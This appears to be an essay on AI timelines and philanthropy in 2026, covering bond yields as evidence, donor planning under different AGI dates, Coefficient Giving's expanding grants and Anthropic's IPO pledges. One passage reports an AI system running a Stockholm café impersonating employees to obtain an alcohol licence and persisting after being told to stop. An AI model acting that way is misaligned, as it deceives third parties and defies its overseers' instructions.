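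High interest rates would be good evidence that investors expect transformative AI, but ordinary rates are weaker evidence that they don't, because a small probability of it has very little effect on a long-term bond's return. For example, a bond that pays $1 in 30 years is worth about 41 cents today in the ordinary case, where the return is 3% a year. If explosive growth of 30% a year begins in ten years, the bond is worth a fraction of a cent. An investor who gives explosive growth a 10% chance will pay about 37 cents, which raises the yearly return only to 3.35%. At a 50% chance, the return is about 5.3%.

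If every investor had shared Karnofsky's 2016 forecast of a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years, the effect on long-term interest rates would have been too small to distinguish from ordinary movements.

The yield on 30-year inflation-protected US government bonds rose from below zero at the end of 2021 to about 2.5% in 2025. We can't attribute this large rise to AI, because central banks were raising rates to fight inflation and governments were borrowing heavily. A yield of 2.5% is also normal for an economy that people expect to grow at its usual pace. It is hard to reconcile with investors being nearly certain of AGI by the mid-2030s, but a sizeable minority of them could still expect it.

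Some commentators had dismissed the essay because they thought few investors had considered AGI. By 2026 investors had clearly noticed AI. Wiblin estimates that technology companies are investing about $600 billion in it this year, and that they need about as much in yearly revenue to earn a good return. OpenAI and Anthropic together were on course to earn at a rate of more than $200 billion a year by the end of 2026. Wiblin thinks the industry could become profitable without superintelligence if present trends last another couple of years. An investor can therefore buy AI shares because she expects a very useful product, without having an opinion about AGI.

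Revenue is also an unreliable guide to the date because its growth has to slow. If Anthropic's revenue kept growing as it did in the first months of 2026, it would equal the output of the whole world in early 2028. The AI Futures Project already assumes a slowdown.

### Two donors, 2029 and 2050

Two hypothetical donors in late 2026 want to reduce the same risk, but one has a median AGI date of 2029 and the other 2050. For simplicity, each believes that AGI has the same chance of arriving every year if it hasn't arrived already. That chance is about 21% for the first donor and about 3% for the second. The table shows how likely each donor thinks a grant is to produce results at a useful time.

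| Grant | When it helps | 2029 donor | 2050 donor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A team that tests today's AI systems | AGI within 4 years | 60% | 11% |
| A programme that trains researchers from scratch | AGI after more than 7 years | 20% | 82% |
| A fund that waits 15 years | AGI after more than 15 years | 3% | 65% |

The donors disagree most about saving. The 2050 donor's probability that the waiting fund will be useful is about 20 times the 2029 donor's, while their probabilities differ by a factor of about four for training and five and a half for testing. Real grants are less clear-cut. A testing team may develop methods that people still use in 2045, and its staff may train the next generation, which would make the team more attractive to the 2050 donor.

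Many grant decisions don't depend on the date. If the testing team does ten times as much good as bed nets by the 2029 donor's estimate, it does almost twice as much good as nets by the 2050 donor's, and both should fund it. The date changes the decision only if the 2029 donor estimates that the team does less than about five and a half times as much good as nets. At three times, the 2029 donor funds the team and the 2050 donor buys nets. Protecting AI models from theft, preparing for engineered pandemics and helping governments hire technical experts could all be useful on either date. Bed nets also do about the same amount of good whichever date is right.

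A factor of five and a half is small compared with the uncertainty about what the money achieves. Published estimates of the cost per living person saved by reducing the risk range from about $1 to $80,000. Unless a donor can narrow that range, learning whether grants work would often improve her choices more than learning the exact date of AGI.

Most donors don't know which forecaster to believe. A donor who thinks the two views equally likely to be right should put about a 35% chance on AGI within four years and a 51% chance on it taking more than seven, so she has good reason to fund both testing and training. If she instead averaged the medians and planned for 2040, she might neglect the urgent work, even though by her own beliefs it is worth more than half of what the 2029 donor thinks it is worth.

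The yearly chance of AGI may also fall if it doesn't arrive soon. Wiblin expects AI companies to use a huge share of the world's new chips and memory by 2030, after which they can no longer grow by taking supply from phones and games. His estimates moved about a year earlier in 2026, and he now finds fully automated AI research plausible in 2028, but he still sees a real chance that it will take until the mid-2030s. A donor could therefore spend quickly now and keep some money in case AGI takes longer.

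### What the progress is evidence for

In 2021, Karnofsky replied to Kokotajlo that nobody had got GPT-3 to do much of a person's job. That reply is much weaker now that AI writes most of Anthropic's code. In March 2026, Cotra gave only a 10% chance to full automation of AI research by the end of the year, but wrote that for the first time she saw no solid trend showing that it wouldn't happen soon. The last few years have clearly strengthened the case that AGI will come early.

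They have done much less to show that AGI will decide the long-run future. Lock-in, as MacAskill describes it, requires an AGI that keeps its goals for millions of years and a power strong enough to protect it. We would expect the same progress in programming whether or not lock-in is possible, so that progress is almost no evidence either way. The most important century hypothesis doesn't depend on AGI arriving by 2030, since Karnofsky's median forecast for transformative AI was about 2060 when he proposed it.

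The recent evidence is a little more informative about the danger. To get a licence to sell alcohol, the system running the Stockholm café impersonated an employee of Andon Labs. After the company told it to stop, it tried again under another employee's name. The offence was small, but this kind of behaviour would be dangerous in a more powerful system, and better programming skills had evidently not removed it.

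Progress in AI might also change what a donor can buy. Greenblatt has used AI for parts of safety projects that would take a person between a day and a few weeks. He expects AI will soon often manage many weeks of well-specified safety research. According to a Redwood Research analysis that Wiblin cites, AI completes METR's tasks for about 3% of what a person would cost. A safety group could then do far more with the same grant, provided it has people with the judgement to choose projects and catch mistakes. But AI companies can use the same cheap labour to make their systems more powerful, and the industry's investment this year is hundreds of times what Coefficient Giving was on track to commit to AI safety.

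## 2024 to 2026: the money grows to billions

In 2024, Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, AI security and bringing people into the field. It committed $351 million in 2025 and expected to pass $1 billion in 2026, about six times the 2024 total. In August 2026 alone, it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

This growth was far from certain at the start of the year. Berger warned in March that AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026. If he had to choose, he would rather staff helped start organisations that could grow in 2027 and 2028.

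### Larger grants and quicker decisions

Much of the growth came from very large grants. Most of the grants over $20 million that Coefficient Giving has ever made for catastrophic risks date from 2026. Its largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving that works on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend. Redwood Research is due to receive more than $70 million over two years. Epoch AI, which collects data on AI progress, is due to receive $68 million over three years, more than twice what it received in the previous four.

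If bed nets save a life for $5,000, the Resolution grant would have to lower the chance of extinction by about 1 in 250,000 to save as many people alive today, in expectation, as the same money spent on nets.

Coefficient Giving also decides faster. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Twelve days after first talking with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, the funder approved $10 million for him to start an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety.

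Whether such speed is wise depends partly on when AGI arrives. Suppose another month of checks would cut the chance of wasting a grant from 10% to 8%. The checks would raise the grant's expected benefit by about 2% but delay the grantee's start by a month. If AGI is two years away, that month is 4% of the time left, so the funder should skip the checks. If AGI is 20 years away, the month is only 0.4% of the time left, so the funder should do them.

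### Why the funder sped up

Coefficient Giving's first reason is that transformative AI may arrive within a few years. The head of its AI and biosecurity grantmaking cited better AI systems, AI companies' growing revenue and personal experience of using AI every day. Berger took longer to be persuaded. He wrote that for several years he had half expected progress to slow, but it never did. He now thinks continued fast progress is most likely, though he noted that this kind of extrapolation can drive financial bubbles.

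Cari Tuna described a similar change in *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, an interview with Stanford PACS, a university centre that studies philanthropy. She had always felt closest to the work on global health, but she came to feel urgency about AI as well, because she saw it improve year after year and trusted the colleagues who knew most about it.

The other reason is that Coefficient Giving expects many new donors and wants organisations to be ready for them. A research group that doubles in size this year may be able to use a large gift well in 2028, whereas a group that stays small probably can't.

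Coefficient Giving has a separate team, under Claire Zabel, to plan for transformative AI within the next few years, but it says that most of its AI work is "worth doing even under long timelines". That claim is plausible for grants that train researchers or collect data, since people will still need both in 2045, but less plausible for the extra cost of moving fast. Coefficient Giving encourages grantees to budget more for computing power and to pay higher salaries, and experiments on the AI models of 2026 may be of little use if AGI comes in 2050.

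### Dropping the word "longtermism"

None of these reasons mentions a decisive century or the far future. When Karnofsky announced that Berger would become his co-chief executive, Open Philanthropy still called Karnofsky's portfolio "Longtermism" and described it as aimed at the very long-run future. It later renamed the portfolio "Global Catastrophic Risks". Open Philanthropy's *Glossary of terms* explains that these risks "could threaten the lives of many people in the near future". The glossary doesn't date the change, but it came before November 2025, when Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving.

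In October 2025, Coefficient Giving's *AI Program Update* (2025) announced another new name, changing "Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence" to "Navigating Transformative AI", although the vast majority of the money would still go to preventing catastrophes. When the whole organisation changed its name a month later, a staff member wrote in *Big news from Open Philanthropy Coefficient Giving today* that its relationship with effective altruism would stay the same.

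A new name is weak evidence that the grants changed. According to the glossary, staff often ask how much a grant lowers the chance of a catastrophe that endangers billions of people. That is a good question both for donors who count eight billion living people and for donors who count 10^14 future ones. They would disagree mainly about how much to spend and about projects, such as refuges, that matter most after a catastrophe has killed nearly everyone.

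### A billion dollars for global health

In December 2025 Coefficient Giving set aside $175 million for GiveWell's recommendations in 2026. It reported that the assets of Good Ventures had grown by about 50% since the end of 2023 and that the foundation wanted to give faster. Seven months later Coefficient Giving raised the amount to $1 billion. GiveWell made $418 million in grants in 2025 and expected to approach or exceed $1 billion in 2026.

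The main reason was again that more money was expected later, both from Good Ventures and from other donors. If health funders would otherwise spend $1 billion this year and $3 billion next year, and returns are logarithmic, the last dollar spent this year would do three times as much good as the last dollar spent next year. Moving $1 billion from next year to this year would bring spending to $2 billion in each year, and the last dollar would then do equal good in both.

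Coefficient Giving said AI progress might reduce the need for health charity later, but called this a secondary factor. Berger and Otis Reid, who leads the health portfolio, have different AI timelines. They also disagreed slightly about worldview diversification, the policy of dividing funding among several plausible moral outlooks. Berger thought GiveWell's safer, better-tested grants added a little value as diversification, while Reid thought the organisation's cost-effectiveness threshold already accounted for this.

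A funder can therefore take early AGI seriously and still give a very large sum to vaccines and bed nets. But giving $1 billion each to AI safety and health does not mean that Coefficient Giving thinks a dollar does as much good in either area. Although it tries to equalise returns between GiveWell's recommendations and the rest of its health work, Berger says it does so only "sometimes" across causes, and it has published no common figure for AI safety and health. The health money is also a one-off increase. If it falls back to $175 million in 2027 while AI safety stays at $1 billion, AI safety will receive more than five times as much.

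### Anthropic goes public

Much of the money Coefficient Giving expects would come from people who got rich from AI. On 18 November 2026 Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each in its stock market listing, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) explains what Anthropic's founders and staff have promised to give away. The table values each promise at the listing price.

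| Promise | Value at $83 a share | What has happened so far | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledges | $112 billion | The seven founders have stated an intention that they can revoke | Undecided |
| Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | Anthropic has moved the shares to a company that it wholly owns | Open |
| Employees' pledges | about $20 billion | Most employees cannot sell or give away the bulk of their shares until spring 2027 | No common cause |
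| Anthropic's match of employees' pledges | about $46 billion | The amount depends on what employees pledge | No common cause |

TechCrunch estimated the employees' figures. About half the staff take part, and the company matches pledged shares three to one for longer-serving employees and one to one for newer ones. Many donors will probably use donor-advised funds, which have no deadline for passing the money on to working charities.

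Each founder has promised to donate 80% of their personal stake. Anthropic's prospectus describes the pledges as voluntary, with no fixed recipients or timing. The founders must also keep most of their shares for up to a year, though they can release some after about six months. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that each planned to sell about 3.4 million shares in the listing, which would bring in about $280 million per founder at the final price, so the lock-up doesn't prevent them from making large gifts now.

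The value of the pledges changes quickly. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, valued them at the last private share price in October. At the listing price a few weeks later, they were worth 41% more. The shares rose on their first day of trading, but Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet* reports that they had fallen below the listing price by the following Tuesday.

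The Public Benefit Fund holds 5% of Anthropic, and the board may add 2% each time the company's value rises by half. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) says that the fund might make large donations to charities or pay particular groups of people directly, and gives AI's effects on workers as an example of a problem it could address. Anthropic set up the fund as an ordinary company instead of a charity so that it could switch between kinds of giving. Anthropic still controls the fund's shares and has announced no date for the first payment.

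By comparison, very little money has reached recipients. Anthropic promised $50 million to a fund for charities in the San Francisco Bay Area, and the first $500,000 went to a food bank, a toy programme and two other local causes. It has also committed $200 million to study and address AI's effects on jobs, and $150 million to a fellowship that places people at nonprofits to help them use AI.

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, is further along. It planned to give away $1 billion in 2026 and had announced about $130 million in grants by the summer. Its causes are life sciences, the economic effects of AI, support for communities and "AI resilience". AI resilience covers biosecurity, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and AI's effects on young people, so only part of the money would go towards preventing a catastrophe.

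Nobody has promised a fixed share of the Anthropic money to AI safety either. If the founders gave AI safety a tenth of what they pledged, spread over ten years, that would be about $1.1 billion a year, roughly what Coefficient Giving gives now. A hundredth would be $110 million a year.

Coefficient Giving's *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) treats the money a cause will receive as the product of three uncertain numbers: what the assets are worth, what share of them goes to philanthropy soon, and what share of that goes to the cause. If each is half of what a funder expects, the cause gets an eighth of the expected money. Coefficient Giving thinks the total for global health is as likely to be much larger than expected as to be low or zero.

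### Are there enough people and projects?

Kumar Garg, who runs the nonprofit Renaissance Philanthropy, said in a November 2026 Associated Press report that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard." Coefficient Giving has the same trouble and says that a shortage of staff time is the main thing preventing it from doing more. It planned to hire about 70 people in 2026, but some candidates could earn millions of dollars a year doing safety work at an AI company.

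Large grants partly solve this problem, because investigating one grant of $160 million takes much less time than investigating 160 grants of $1 million. But the results then depend on a few judgements being right, and the grantees still have to find staff. Berger is considering higher pay at Coefficient Giving and expects to support higher pay at grantees too. This enlarges the field if it attracts people who would otherwise have designed advertising software. If it moves a safety researcher from Anthropic to Redwood, the field doesn't grow, and the only gain is the work she can do better outside the company, such as publishing results that would embarrass it.

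Each extra dollar will probably do less good as funding grows. In 2016 Karnofsky guessed that ten times as much money would do about twice as much good in a field like this. By that guess, six times the 2024 funding would do only about 70% more good.

Berger reasonably replies that the opportunities have changed too. As AI systems improved, researchers could test safety ideas on them directly, and by early 2025 he thought the field was limited more by money and people than by a lack of useful research to do. In 2025, Coefficient Giving's technical safety team made over 200 grants totalling $157 million, more than three times the $46 million it gave in 2024. He also says that many of Coefficient Giving's best grants became possible only after its staff recruited a founder or helped set up an organisation. A funder that only gave more money to existing groups would miss these grants.

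This makes the decline less steep but requires more work from grantmakers for each new organisation, at least at first. Coefficient Giving has opened programmes to find founders for both AI safety and global health. In the health programme, it favours funds that could later absorb $100 million or more from other donors. That capacity is useful when a lot more money is coming, but a fund that can absorb the money may not spend it well. Coefficient Giving acknowledges this danger and says it expects to keep turning down good proposals so that it can concentrate on the most important ones.

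### Evidence that the grants work

The best-documented success is MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers. Coefficient Giving first gave it $250,000 in 2019, when students were running it as a side project. Its first cohort had five fellows. It now runs several cohorts a year, each with around 100 people, accepts 4–7% of applicants and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. Berger disclosed that his wife works at MATS.

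These figures show that a small grant can help to start a large programme, but they don't show how many of those careers MATS caused. People who can get into such a selective programme might have found similar jobs without it. If half of the alumni now in the field would have entered it anyway, MATS is responsible for about 40 careers per 100 people it trains, not 80. A better test would compare applicants who barely got in with those who just missed.

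Coefficient Giving makes broader claims that are harder to check. Writing about 2023, Open Philanthropy said its early commitment to AI safety had contributed to greater awareness of the risks and to the first steps to reduce them, though it called its role in that year's developments "sometimes modest". That is believable, but ChatGPT also made people think about AI that year, and nobody knows how much less concern there would have been without the grants.

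In global health, the organisation can estimate the final result. It believes its grants to GiveWell's recommendations have saved over 100,000 lives. These grants came to a little over $1 billion, or roughly $10,000 per life, although some of the money paid for other benefits and recent grants haven't had their full effect yet. For AI safety, it can count researchers, papers and investigations, but not catastrophes that didn't happen. Tuna accepts this as part of funding uncertain work, and says "you can't fully defend" such decisions yet.

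She also gives an example of the harm caution can do. Coefficient Giving identified lead poisoning as a possible cause to fund in 2019 but was slow to act, partly because it was waiting for more data, while lead went on damaging children's brains. The comparison with AI is imperfect, because everyone agrees that lead is harmful and that removing it helps. A funder who acts early on AI has less reason to be confident that her grants do more good than harm.

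### Donors who got rich from AI

Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* quotes a prediction that donors from the AI industry will be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them". They may prefer research that makes AI products more reliable to campaigns to stop companies from building them. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her group to serve Anthropic's interests. This is hard to assess, since a funder could also reject PauseAI because it thinks a pause is a bad idea or the group's tactics don't work.

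Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, has argued for safety measures that do not slow companies down. He led the writing of an Anthropic policy that recommends independent reviews of AI companies' safety claims by groups with no financial interest in Anthropic. He also pointed out that Anthropic employees could become a major source of donations to the kind of nonprofit that might do these reviews. A nonprofit that got half its budget from Anthropic shareholders would not be very independent, even if its reviewers owned no shares themselves.

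The conflict may get worse as the company grows. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's prospectus as a plan to have AI build better AI, and says Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. Many AI safety donors regard this use of AI as one of the main dangers.

A donor who only wanted to do good would have little reason to protect her fortune in this way. Suppose she has $1 billion in AI shares, all meant for charity, and a new safety law would cut their value by 30%. She would lose $300 million, enough to save 60,000 lives with bed nets at $5,000 per life. The law would be worth that loss if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than about 1 in 130,000. But most donors have other motives. Even if the Anthropic founders keep their promises, they will still own an average of about $4 billion in shares each, and they will have spent years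 telling others that the company makes AI safer.

Moskovitz and Tuna removed one such motive when they moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit, though the money available for their causes still depends on the stake's value. As a simple safeguard, AI-company donors could give some of their money unconditionally to funds whose managers have no ties to the industry and can support its critics.

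The problem extends to people who write about it. Transformer disclosed that Coefficient Giving is its main funder.

### Private money and public decisions

Tuna considers freedom from voters and shareholders one of philanthropy's advantages because donors can support research that might take decades to produce results. That freedom also worries critics, who argue, as Dagens PS summarises, that letting billionaires decide which problems matter most gives a few very rich people disproportionate influence over society. AI policy is a difficult case because laws on AI apply to everyone, including people who have never heard of the donors behind them.

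Supporters can reply that AI companies have strong commercial reasons to move fast, and that nobody has a comparable reason to pay for safety. If philanthropists withdrew, the companies would gain influence and voters probably wouldn't. I find this a convincing argument for involving some philanthropists, but it does little to justify one funder supplying most of the philanthropic money for AI safety, as Coefficient Giving probably still did in 2026.

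Coefficient Giving says it wants global health to become less dependent on any single funder, including itself, partly to reduce the risk of groupthink. AI safety needs this more, because it has no equivalent of the Gates Foundation. The Anthropic money could add thousands of donors, but they may not be very independent. Nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in early 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined.

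*Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new 'public benefit fund'* (2026) reports that Elon Musk suggested a more radical solution, which was to give the fund's shares directly to the public. At the listing price, that would come to about $200 for every American, or $9 for everyone in the world. People could decide what to do with the money, but hardly anyone would spend $9 on safety research that benefits everyone else as much as it benefits them. That is the usual reason for funding such things through taxes or charity.

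The objection is much weaker for research grants than for money spent on political campaigns. A foundation that pays mathematicians to study AI does not take away anyone's vote. Anthropic has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving, but the company separately gave $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. Donors to such campaigns could support only policies that ordinary citizens would be willing to pay for, the test that Shulman and Thornley proposed for governments.

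### Should small donors give first?

In December 2025 Jeff Kaufman, who directs a project to detect new pathogens at the nonprofit SecureBio, reasoned that if a lot of Anthropic money is about to reach the charities ordinary donors support, those donors' dollars are worth more now than they will be next year. He said he would probably follow this reasoning in his own giving. He also noted that if the AI boom collapses, courts will have no reason to take back gifts of shares that employees earned honestly, whereas they could take back donations after the fraud at FTX.

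The argument for giving now depends on what happens if the expected money doesn't arrive. Suppose a field's funding is equally likely to triple next year or stay the same. Under logarithmic returns, a dollar saved until then does on average two thirds as much good as a dollar given today, so the donor should give now. But if the alternative to tripling is that AI shares crash and the field's funding halves, a dollar saved for the crash would do twice as much good as one given today. The average over both outcomes is then about 1.17 times the value of giving today. A small donor could therefore do more good by keeping some money for a crash, when charities that had hired for a boom would need it badly.

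Coefficient Giving's increased spending further weakens Kaufman's argument. The funder expects far more donations next year and is spending more now, so it has already filled some of the gaps that Kaufman hoped small donors would fill.

What a small donor funds may matter more than when she gives. If she thinks groups such as PauseAI US do useful work, she can support them in any year, because donors with Anthropic shares probably won't fund them.
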